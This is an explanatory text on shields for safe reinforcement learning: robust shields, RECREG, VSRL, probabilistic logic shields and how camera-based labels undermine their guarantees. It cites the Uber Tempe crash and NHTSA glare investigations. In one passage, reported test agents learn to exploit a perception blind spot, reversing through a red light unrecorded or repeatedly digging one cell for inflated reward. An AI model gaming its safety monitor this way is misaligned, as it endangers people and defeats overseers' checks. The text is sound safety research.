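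*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.18 for 10 slides in 100 attempts, and narrows to about 0.094 to 0.106 for 1,000 slides in 10,000 attempts.

An MDP with such sets of possible probabilities is a robust MDP. The shield treats it as a game in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can ensure from state s against this adversary. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

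β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions that the intervals allow for state s and action a. For the robot in the second row from the stairs, which falls within two steps only if it slides twice, the estimated risk is 0.1² = 0.01. With the upper end of the interval, it is about 0.18² ≈ 0.03.

To limit the total risk of a run, the shield keeps a budget, the probability of violation it still allows. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each state s must receive at least β(s), and the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst-case transition probabilities.

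This resolves the difficulty at Heck and colleagues' fork, with its two equally likely branches and total risk limit of 0.5. The agent has to declare in advance what it would do on each branch, for example by assigning a risk budget of 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right. The expected budget is 0.5, so the shield permits this choice. If the agent knows only that the probability of going left is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case expected budget is 0.6, which exceeds the limit, so the shield blocks it.

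*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that every policy that follows the shield satisfies the limit, whichever probabilities in the intervals are the true ones. It also proves that, for a finite robust MDP with an exact β, the shield allows every policy that satisfies the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If the shield uses a coarser abstraction, the safety result still holds, but the second result also requires each sequence of abstract states and actions to correspond to only one real sequence.

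The guarantee therefore holds with the confidence that all the intervals are right at once, so each interval needs a much higher confidence than the whole. In a model with 2,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. If one is wrong, the shield's model is wrong too, just as with a faulty abstraction, but the designer has chosen how likely this is.

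Samples alone can never rule out a transition. After 100 attempts without a slide, the 95% interval for the probability of a slide still runs from 0 to about 0.036. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If that minimum is 0.05 and the lower limits for the observed outcomes add up to more than 0.95, less than 0.05 remains for any other outcome, so the unobserved ones can be ruled out.

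The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be computed. Shields that used plain frequencies often missed it with small and moderate samples, although their rewards were often high. In the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield computed from the true probabilities.

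Each safety rate in these tests came from 15 episodes, so a single violation changed it by almost 7 percentage points. The tests could therefore reveal large failures but not small ones, and the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

Collecting the samples may be harder than computing the shield. A 9-by-9 grid with five actions has 405 state-action pairs, so taking 20,000 samples of each requires 8.1 million samples. The samples must also cover dangerous actions, and the program has to collect them before it has a shield. The experiments used a simulator, where this is acceptable.

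### RECREG: knowing, estimating or bypassing the probabilities

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that can work with different amounts of knowledge. It trains a task policy to earn reward and, at the same time, a backup policy only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes too risky an action, the backup policy acts instead.

Both policies operate in a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a state of the automaton that tracks the safety rule. Its transition probabilities are

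P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function and Δ the automaton's transition function. Breaking the rule then means reaching a pair whose automaton state is unsafe. One test environment, a 15-by-15 grid, has a rule with a ten-step deadline. Its automaton has 22 states, so the product has 225 × 22 = 4,950.

The backup policy receives a penalty when it reaches an unsafe pair. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, a violation after 100 steps would count only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so the policy might merely postpone violations. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore apply no discount before a violation, which makes minimizing the penalty the same as minimizing the probability that a violation ever happens.

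At step t, the shield checks how likely a violation would be if the agent took the proposed action and the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. It permits the action if this probability is below a budget εₜ. The budgets for all steps must add up to at most ε, the risk the designer accepts for the whole run. For ε = 0.05 and episodes of 400 steps, an equal division gives 0.000125 per step. For endless runs, the budgets have to shrink over time. One suitable series starts at about 0.03 and falls to 0.0003 by the tenth step.

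Equal budgets can be needlessly strict because most steps use little of their share. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step and adjusts what remains to account for the agent's survival so far.

Their main theorem states that the total risk stays below ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. To show this, they add up the budgets εₜ, where the probability of a violation between each permitted action and the task policy's next action is below εₜ. This sum leaves out the backup policy's risk before the first permitted action, and a small example shows that the omission matters.

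Suppose ε is 0.1, with a budget of 0.05 for each of the first two steps. In the starting state, every action causes a violation with probability 0.09 and otherwise leads to a state where the agent can stay safely. The shield rejects the first proposal, but the backup policy must take the same risk. At the second step, the shield permits an action with a risk of 0.04. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126, which is more than 0.1. In general, the total risk is at most the sum of the budgets plus the backup policy's risk from the start, which is negligible when the agent starts somewhere safe.

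RECREG has three modes for environments small enough to store a value for every state and action in a table:

- **Exact:** the program knows the transition probabilities and computes the safest policy and the risks before training. The guarantee applies from the first step.
- **Model-based:** the program estimates the probabilities from observed frequencies and computes the risks from them during training. The guarantee applies with high probability after enough visits to every pair of a state and an action.
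- **Model-free:** the program learns the risks directly from experience, without estimating the probabilities. The guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training.

All three modes assume that a danger shows up within some finite number of steps, as when a car that is too close to stop soon hits the obstacle. The designer chooses this number, and setting it too low creates the same blind spot as in the Atari shield.

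For the 400-state bridge environment with a budget of 0.000125 per step, "enough visits" means several hundred billion visits to every pair, according to the formulas in the proof. The model-based mode ran at about 1,000 steps a second there, and training runs took from minutes to hours, so the theorem doesn't cover the measured runs. The results for this mode have to be judged without the theorem's guarantee.

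The table gives the share of episodes without a violation over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs:

| Environment and number of states | Required | No shield | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 20 | 0.96 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Bridge with lava, 400 | 0.95 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Grid with ten-step rule, 225 | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
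| Small *Pac-Man*, 8,124 | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 |

The exact mode met the requirement everywhere except in media streaming, where it fell short by about one standard error. For the grid, the paper's list of settings gives the requirement as 0.975 instead of 0.99, and the model-free mode would meet the lower figure.

*Pac-Man*, the largest environment, was the hardest. The model-free agent was caught in about one episode in ten. The model-based agent was caught much less often, but its average reward was only 0.06 out of 1, compared with 0.995 in the exact mode. None of the seven other methods in the comparison reached the required 0.99 there either. The figures exclude early training, when the model-based and model-free modes have learned the least about the dangers.

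Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which is also given the probabilities and, like the robust shield, divides a risk budget among the possible next states. Although ProbShield is less restrictive in theory, the exact mode earned more reward in all four environments. They attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices at each step, which makes learning harder.

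The model-based mode also becomes slow as environments grow. In *Pac-Man*, the exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps a second. The model-based mode ran at 250 when it computed the risks exactly and 27 when it estimated them from 10,000 simulated runs per decision. For larger environments, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the tables with neural networks, and the guarantees then depend on how accurate the learned model is. In all three modes, the method assumes that the labels the automaton reads are correct.

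## Why camera images and other raw inputs break the construction

In the 2017 *Seaquest* experiment, the agent learned from the screen, while Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs from the simulator's memory. The experiment shows that a shield can enforce its two surfacing rules on an agent treated as a black box.

The *Seaquest* experiment doesn't show that a shield can work from pictures, although the game would have been an easy place to try. The screen always shows the oxygen bar and the row of diver icons in the same places, so a short program could read both by checking a few pixels. The two rules also don't cover the enemies that the submarine has to dodge or destroy, so the shield never had to locate a moving object. On a street, a shield working from camera images would have to locate pedestrians, who can appear anywhere in the picture.

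### From labels to pixels

The shield's guarantee is about the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), …, where f is the labelling function, s the true state and a the action. With a camera, each step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The camera turns s into an image y, which also depends on the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens.
3. A perception program turns y into a label g(y).
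4. The shield looks up the permitted actions for g(y).

As long as the labels g(y) that the shield receives fit the abstraction, the proof still guarantees that the sequence of labels and actions never breaks the formula. The designer can conclude that the real sequence also obeys it only if g(y) equals f(s) at every step, or differs only where the difference is harmless.

Neither the formula nor the abstraction supplies such a g. The formula G ¬(pedestrian ahead ∧ accelerate) uses the fact "pedestrian ahead" without describing what a pedestrian looks like. The abstraction describes how that fact can change, but not how it appears in an image. In the lava test by Pranger and Könighofer, the rule refers to a ready-made fact called "AgentLava", which the grid world can supply because its own program placed the lava.

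Including the camera in the abstraction would require modeling the link between the true state and the raw input. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) points out that this link involves environmental conditions and is extremely hard to model directly. Later methods instead assume a limit on a detector's error, measure how often it errs, or learn a model from the images.

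The same problem affects reward machines, which are finite automata that read labels and output rewards. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that labelling functions in many practical settings are "by necessity, noisy and uncertain", because they rely on images and other sensor data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods for learning reward machines still assume perfect labels. The method it introduced learned from noisy labels and performed about as well as methods given handcrafted reward machines.

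An occasional wrong label may lower the return only slightly, because the return is a sum of rewards, but a single violation breaks a safety rule that begins with "always".

### Why an image cannot serve as the label

Using the image itself as the label would let the shield skip the perception program, but it would create too many labels for the algorithm to check. In the water tank's game, the algorithm checked all 100 labels in every position. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels has three bytes per pixel, or 230,400 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 550,000 digits.

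Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write the safety rule in terms of pixels. A formula over pixels is built from statements such as "the red value in row 120, column 160 is above 200", and nobody can usefully define "pedestrian" in those terms. The same person produces very different pixel values in a dark coat and in a yellow one, and a passing shadow can change thousands of pixels at once. The designer would also need an abstraction that covers which images can follow a given image after each action.

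A neural network that detects pedestrians is technically a very long formula over pixels. But it is learned from examples, and nobody can prove that it matches the meaning of "pedestrian" without a definition to compare it with.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the learned representations that perception systems use and the simple variables that temporal logic needs. Checking a fact such as "the gripper is holding the object" requires an extra classifier, detector or handcrafted program, which adds its own errors. Adding a rule about dropping objects later may require another one.

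One proposal is to replace named facts with similarity to reference pictures. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and a basic fact holds if this vector is close enough to that of a reference picture. In one example, the reference pictures show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule is that the object must remain ungrasped. The threshold for the distance to the nearest reference picture is 0.409. Over four steps, this distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the program reports a violation at the fourth step, when the gripper has grasped the object.

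Formulas can therefore be written over images, but their meaning depends on a network and on a threshold fitted to data. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between vectors may not match the distinction the rule needs. Their program only reports violations. To prevent them, a shield would need a model of how each action changes these distances.

### A missed hazard

Suppose a delivery robot must never drive into a person. A person steps in front of it, but the detector labels the path as empty. The shield applies the rule correctly to this wrong label and lets the robot drive on.

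A shield that interferes as little as possible leaves little room for such errors, because it lets the agent go right up to the last safe position. The tank's shield permits opening the valve at 92 litres. If the gauge reading taken from a camera image is 92 when the tank holds 95, the compulsory three seconds of inflow may bring the level to 101 litres.

Making the perception program err on the side of caution does not always help, because the safer direction of error can depend on the situation. A reading that is too high is harmless when the tank is nearly full, but when the tank is nearly empty it could make the shield permit closing the valve, and the tank might run dry.

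Small error rates add up over many steps, just as permitted risks do. If the detector misses a hazard with probability 0.001 at each step, independently, the probability of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. At ten images a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Many misses will do no harm, since the robot may still be far from the hazard and the detector may find it in the next image. But 0.001 per step is far too high if one miss can cause a violation.

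Real errors are often not independent. If low sun hides a person in one image, it probably hides them in the next. In an extreme case, the camera fails completely in one run out of 1,000 and works perfectly in all the others. The average error rate per step is still 0.001, but the probability of any miss during a run falls from 0.63 to 0.001, and the detector misses every hazard in the run where the camera fails.

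Because the detector's errors cluster, combining several images does not reliably prevent missed hazards. If a detector misses a hazard in one image out of a thousand and its errors are independent, it will miss the hazard in three images in a row with probability one in a billion. If a miss in one image always means a miss in all three, that probability is still one in a thousand.

Li and colleagues give an example of a program that wrongly treats linked errors as independent. A mining robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and it estimates a 0.3 chance that one cell contains gold. If the program counts every dig there as a fresh chance, its estimated probability that the robot has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because digging again does not change what the cell contains. In the experiment, the robot learned to dig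 repeatedly in the same place before heading to the depot.

### A wrong label in the shield's memory

When a rule depends on the past, a wrong label can do harm after the camera has recovered. In one of the 2017 grid worlds, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the shield counts them. Suppose the shield gets this fact from a camera, which misses the bomb once, and the abstraction allows the fact to change at any step:

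| Step | Robot on a bomb | Label from the camera | Shield's count | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Bomb | 1 | May stay |
| 2 | Yes | No bomb | 0 | May stay |
| 3 | Yes | Bomb | 1 | May stay |
| 4 | Yes | Bomb | 2 | Must leave |

The robot stays for four steps instead of two, and breaks the rule at step 3, when the camera is working again. If the camera missed the bomb at every second step, the count would never exceed 1 and the robot could stay there forever.

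A more precise abstraction can make the damage worse. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres, but the camera-based reading is wrongly 80 litres for one step. The abstraction rules out such a jump, so the shield enters the "paradise" position and permits everything from then on, even if every later reading is correct. In the original construction, an impossible label means the abstraction is wrong, but when labels come from a camera, a misreading is often more likely.

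*Time to Reason* (2026) illustrates how wrong labels can change the verdict on a whole sequence. A network classifies a series of images, and a temporal-logic rule determines whether the series is compliant. If the network misclassifies some of the images, a series that breaks the rule can count as compliant. During training, the network can learn from such mistakes because it receives the true verdict on the whole series, but a deployed shield receives no such verdict.

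A fatal crash shows how changes in an object's label can damage a system's memory. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had no temporal-logic shield, but its software used objects' labels and past positions to predict where they would go.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it stopped using her earlier positions, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had programmed it to do so out of concern about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most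 of the last six seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

### Facts that one image does not contain

Even a perfect detector can't recover information that is missing from the image. If a robot is about to cross a road and a car is 20 metres away, a sharp photograph looks the same whether the car is parked or moving at 20 metres a second. Crossing is safe if the car is parked but possibly fatal if it is moving, because a car at that speed needs about 29 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared.

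Comparing a car's position in two images gives an estimate of its speed, but magnifies measurement errors. If each position may be off by half a metre and the images are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed may be off by (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.1 = 10 metres a second. With images one second apart, the possible error falls to 1 metre a second, but the robot has to wait longer for the estimate and the car may change speed in the meantime.

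Earlier images don't show a child who has been behind a parked van the whole time. The designer can treat every hidden place as occupied, as Corsi and colleagues did for everything outside their robot's field of view. This is safe if the shield correctly identifies the hidden places and allows for people walking out of them. But on a street lined with parked cars, it may leave the robot with hardly any permitted actions.

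An agent may also learn to exploit a blind spot. In one test by Li and colleagues, an agent with only a forward-facing camera had to collect a package beyond a traffic light and return home. It received a delayed penalty for running a red light, but it couldn't see the light when it reversed into the intersection.

In one version, the agent tracked only the most likely label. Because the light was usually not red, the software recorded no violation when the agent reversed through the intersection. The agent learned to do this to save time, even when the light was red. In another version, the agent tracked the probability of a violation and learned to face the light and wait for green.

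These agents had no shield, but a shield that used the most likely label would have permitted the same manoeuvre. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low, because the agent can learn to seek out situations where errors earn it more reward.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector's measured error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. In control-based shift, the agent visits states in different proportions from those in the data, but the error rate in each state stays the same. In deployment shift, the error rates in individual states change too.

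Suppose a detector misses a hazard with probability 0.0001 on open road and 0.01 at junctions. If junctions make up 1% of the test images, the average miss rate is about 0.0002. If the agent then learns a shortcut and spends half its time at junctions, the average rises to about 0.005, 25 times higher. Reinforcement learning makes control-based shift likely because the policy keeps changing as the agent learns.

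Deployment shift means that the detector encounters conditions its test images did not cover. Suppose the detector misses one hazard in five when the sun is low, but the test images contain no low sun. No calculation from those images could reveal this miss rate.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes crashes in glare and other poor visibility involving FSD, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified during the investigation, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis suggests that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes first identified.

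The investigation was still under way in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Under those conditions, a shield would receive wrong labels. A designer could add a rule that the car must slow down and stop when visibility is poor, but "visibility is poor" is also a label, and these crashes suggest that a camera system can get it wrong too.

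### Fewer labels, separate sensors and simulators

The perception program only has to extract the facts that the shield needs to check safety. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simple game in which the agent collects X's and avoids O's. The safety check requires only the positions of the agent and the O's. The agent can learn about the X's from the full image.

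This makes the labelling task much smaller, but failing to detect an O still means missing a hazard. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts matter. The NTSB found that the Uber car's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Perfect labels would not have helped with a situation the designers had left out.

Dedicated sensors can measure some of the facts a shield needs. A float in the water tank can measure the level directly, and if it is accurate to within 1 litre, the designer can tighten each limit by 1 litre. The shield then blocks opening the valve above 92 litres instead of 93, and closing it below 5 litres instead of 4. The guarantee holds again as long as the sensor stays within its stated accuracy. Battery charge, joint angles and the robot's own speed are often just as easy to measure.

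No comparable sensor exists for "pedestrian" or "the light is red". Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect an obstacle, but software still has to identify it and predict where it will go. The car in Tempe had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

Rewriting the rule can remove the need for some of these labels. With "never hit anything", the shield does not have to tell a person from a bicycle. But it would also have to avoid a drifting plastic bag, and the abstraction would have to cover objects that move in very different ways.

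During training, a simulator can supply all the labels, even if the agent learns only from images. Researchers call this information privileged because the agent will not have it later. But the shield has to stay on after training, and outside the simulator it needs another source of labels.

The simulator can also provide correctly labelled images to train a perception network. Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes in each of three environments, together with the true labels and automaton states. They trained a network to estimate the automaton's current state from everything the agent had observed, instead of labelling each step separately. Agents using this network earned about as much reward as agents that received the true labels.

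A general-purpose model may make this training unnecessary. In the traffic-light test, GPT-4o was almost as useful for labelling pictures as a network trained for the task. But the pictures were simple drawings of a grid, and GPT-4o only had to name the colour of one cell.

Li and colleagues warn that their best method may perform poorly when some events are too rare in the training data. For a shield, these include dangerous events, which shielded training makes even rarer because the shield keeps the agent away from violations. A designer can add dangerous scenes to the simulator, but only those that someone has thought of, and the network will still have learned from simulated images instead of real ones.

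## Putting an object detector in front of the shield

The most direct way to get a shield's labels from camera images is to train an object detector, assume that its errors stay below a known limit, and widen the shield's margins to match. Nathan Hunt, Nathan Fulton and colleagues did this in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (preprint 2020, conference paper 2021) and called the method Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL). Its learners took no unsafe actions in training, but the test scenes were simple drawings, and nobody can yet prove such an error limit for a real detector.

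### From image to permitted action

To train the detector, Hunt and colleagues need only one picture of each dangerous object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations. Because the program places the objects, it can label every image automatically.

The detector is a small neural network that produces a map for each type of object. Each value in the map is the estimated probability that an object of that type has its centre at that point. The detector reports an object wherever the value is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring value is higher.

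During reinforcement learning, each step runs as follows:

1. The detector turns the current image into a list of positions.
2. The agent, which receives the whole image, proposes an action.
3. A monitor tests the action against the listed positions.
4. If the action passes, the environment executes it. Otherwise the program picks one of the permitted actions at random, each with equal probability, and the environment executes that one.

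This is a post-posed shield that replaces each unsafe action with a random safe one. Hunt and colleagues argue that if the replacement were fixed, the agent couldn't tell the unsafe action from its replacement and would have no reason to avoid the unsafe one. A random replacement makes the outcome more variable, so they expect the agent to learn to avoid unsafe actions.

The detector has to find only the objects that matter for safety, such as the O's in the game of X's and O's.

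Hunt and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies whose every action the monitor permits.

### A monitor derived from a proof

The safety rules in VSRL are not in LTL. They are in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that move in continuous time while a controller makes decisions at intervals. An LTL rule applies to a car's position at each step, whereas differential dynamic logic also covers the motion between steps. The designer has to prove a formula of the form

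init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

Here "init" describes the allowed starting situations, "ctrl" the choices open to the controller, and "plant" the differential equations of motion. The star repeats the cycle of decision and motion any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that a system that starts in an allowed situation stays safe however long it runs and whichever of the listed choices the controller makes.

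The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and stays true after every cycle. For a car approaching an obstacle, the invariant is that full braking would still stop it in time. The invariant serves the same purpose as the winning region of a safety game, but it is a formula instead of a list of positions, so the designer doesn't have to divide the space into cells.

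The monitor, derived from the proved formula, is a single arithmetic condition on the current positions and the proposed action, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Building and verifying the model beforehand is harder, because someone has to do it for each new kind of environment and no algorithm can prove or disprove every such formula.

Fulton and Platzer's earlier scheme had a second monitor that checked whether the environment behaved as the model predicted. VSRL omits this monitor, so it can't detect when the model is wrong.

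### Four assumptions

The safety proof rests on four assumptions:

- **Bounded detection errors:** every detected position lies within a known distance ε of the object's true position.
- **Available safe actions:** the starting state is safe, and every state that the agent can reach through safe actions offers at least one safe action.
- **Correct model of the environment:** the equations of motion allow every safety-relevant change that can really happen.
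- **Correct model of the agent:** the description of the controller allows everything the agent's actions can really do.

The bound on detection errors replaces the usual assumption that the shield receives true labels. In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues call all four of their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems, but in the conference version they call the error bound strong. They point out that there is no way to verify that a detector's errors stay within ε, and no compelling evidence that position errors cover all the ways detectors fail. They keep the assumption because no guarantee is possible without some limit on the vision system's errors.

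### How ε widens the braking margin

Suppose a car drives at speed v straight towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to B and chooses a new acceleration every T seconds. If it chooses acceleration a, it travels vT + ½aT² before its next decision and then has speed v + aT. Stopping from that speed at full braking takes a further distance of (v + aT)²/(2B).

If the detector locates both the car and the obstacle to within ε, the measured distance d may be up to 2ε too long. The monitor therefore permits a only if

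d − 2ε > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2B).

Hunt and colleagues give an equivalent condition in their own example, where each position may be off by ε/2 and the margin is ε. For a car at 10 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and decides every half second, the measured distance must exceed these values:

| Action | Exact positions | ε = 0.5 m | ε = 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.35 m | 18.35 m | 21.35 m |
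| Hold speed | 15 m | 16 m | 19 m |
| Brake fully | 10 m | 11 m | 14 m |

The condition leaves no margin for error in the speed. In the experiments with moving vehicles, Hunt and colleagues assume separate sensors for speed and heading, so the detector supplies only positions. If the car were really travelling at 11 metres a second instead of 10, holding speed would require 17.6 metres even with exact positions.

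Errors that change from one image to the next can also leave the monitor with no action to permit. With ε = 0.5 metres, suppose the measured distance is 16.1 metres and the true distance is 15.1. The monitor permits the car to hold its speed, and half a second later the true distance is 10.1 metres. Full braking takes 10 metres, so the car can still stop. But if the new measurement is a metre too short, it is 9.1 metres, which is below the 11 the monitor requires even for full braking, so the monitor permits nothing. The assumption that a safe action is always available excludes this case, but the designer has to make that assumption true, for example by always permitting full braking.

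No value of ε accounts for an object that the detector misses. If the map's highest value for the obstacle is 0.49, the detector reports nothing there. The monitor tests actions only against objects the detector reports, so it would permit full acceleration at any distance from the obstacle.

### Four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with ordinary PPO in four environments:

- **X's and O's:** the agent gains 1 for each X, loses 1 for each O and loses 0.01 at every step.
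- **Cruise control:** a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding:** the agent crosses a plane to a goal, and the episode ends if it hits an obstacle.
- **Cleaning up:** the agent earns reward for removing messes. Hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, so the agent could profit from collisions.

The preprint gives these medians over at least four runs:

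| Environment | Unsafe actions in training, PPO / VSRL | Final reward, PPO / VSRL |
|---|---|---|
| X's and O's | 7,500 / 0 | 10.5 / 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 / 0 | 529 / 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 / 0 | 0.233 / 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 / 0 | −0.25 / −0.225 |

The conference version has different figures for the X's and O's: 14,108 unsafe actions for PPO, and rewards of 10 for PPO and 14.5 for VSRL. The other three rows are the same.

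The shield barely reduced reward overall, and in cruise control it nearly doubled it. The cleaning task was designed to give the agent an incentive to collide, but neither agent learned the task well, so it is a weak test of how the shield would work with an agent skilled enough to exploit collisions.

The zeros show that a detector and a proof-derived monitor can work together when detection is easy. Detection was easy here because the training images contained the same shapes as the environments, mostly in different positions. One picture of a pedestrian would not be enough to train a detector to recognize every pedestrian on a street. Speed is less of a problem, since the detector design that VSRL adapts processes 52 to 142 images a second and also works on real photographs. It is still unknown whether any usable ε holds for real street scenes.

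### Keeping the detector's doubts

A threshold of 0.5 discards information, because an estimated probability of 0.49 has the same effect as one of 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead passes the probabilities to the rules. Suppose a network estimates a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

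The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with lava near the agent:

| Move | Original policy | Probability of lava | Shielded policy |
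|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 |

The chance of stepping into lava falls from 0.64 to 0.20. That is still high, considering that moving down carries no risk. A shield that rounded the readings to 0 or 1 would block "right" completely, reducing the risk to about 0.03.

Besides reweighting the policy, Yang and colleagues add a penalty of −log P(safe) during training, where P(safe) is the shielded policy's overall probability of a safe action. The calculation is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can compute how a small change in the policy would affect safety, even for actions the agent hasn't tried. They prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state, according to the probabilities in the rules, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent will never break a rule.

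They tested the method with image networks that were over 99% accurate on 100 validation images, which is a small sample for measuring such a low error rate. The comparison shield rounded the same readings to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues label it "VSRL", but it lacks the proof-derived monitor, so its violations do not contradict Hunt and colleagues' zeros. The table gives violations during learning on a normalized scale, with perfect readings first and the networks' readings second:

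| Environment | No shield | Rounded readings | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fires, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Fixed fires, random moves | 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.35 |
| One moving ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Two moving ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Car, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Car, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

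Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the readings harms safety. But the shield with rounded readings did about as badly when the readings were perfect, so perception errors can't explain most of its violations. The rules themselves were incomplete, because they covered only the next step or two and those for the car left out its momentum.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but soon becomes too slow. In a ghost maze, extending the look-ahead from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but raised the evaluation time from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps, evaluation took 27 seconds.

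In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by learning from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to stay safe. On their larger map, this cut violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same manoeuvres. They assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Debot and colleagues, who built shields for the game platform MiniHack, also used perfect sensors, so neither group tested shielding with mistaken perception.

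### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It could supply labels without a purpose-built detector, since the designer only has to describe each fact in words. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) does this for robot planning. The prompt contains camera images and a list of facts such as "Cooked(patty1)", and the model marks each fact true, false or unknown. A shield could treat "unknown" as a hazard.

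*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wrong labels of this kind reduce a learner's performance. It used a 31-billion-parameter model to label images for reward machines, which give rewards but do not block actions. In a simple grid world, the model's labels were as useful as the true ones. In a simulated robot task, where the agent had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, policies succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with true labels. The model was least reliable at recognizing a closed drawer or window.

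Parac, Ardon and colleagues reached even 53% success only by correcting for labelling errors. They measured the model's error rates for each fact and used them to track a probability distribution over the reward machine's states. When they treated every label as correct, success fell to 16%. They also tested a grid task where the agent had to visit objects in order and avoid triangles. Flipping 2% of the labels at random lowered success from 95% to 85% with the correction and to 70% without it.

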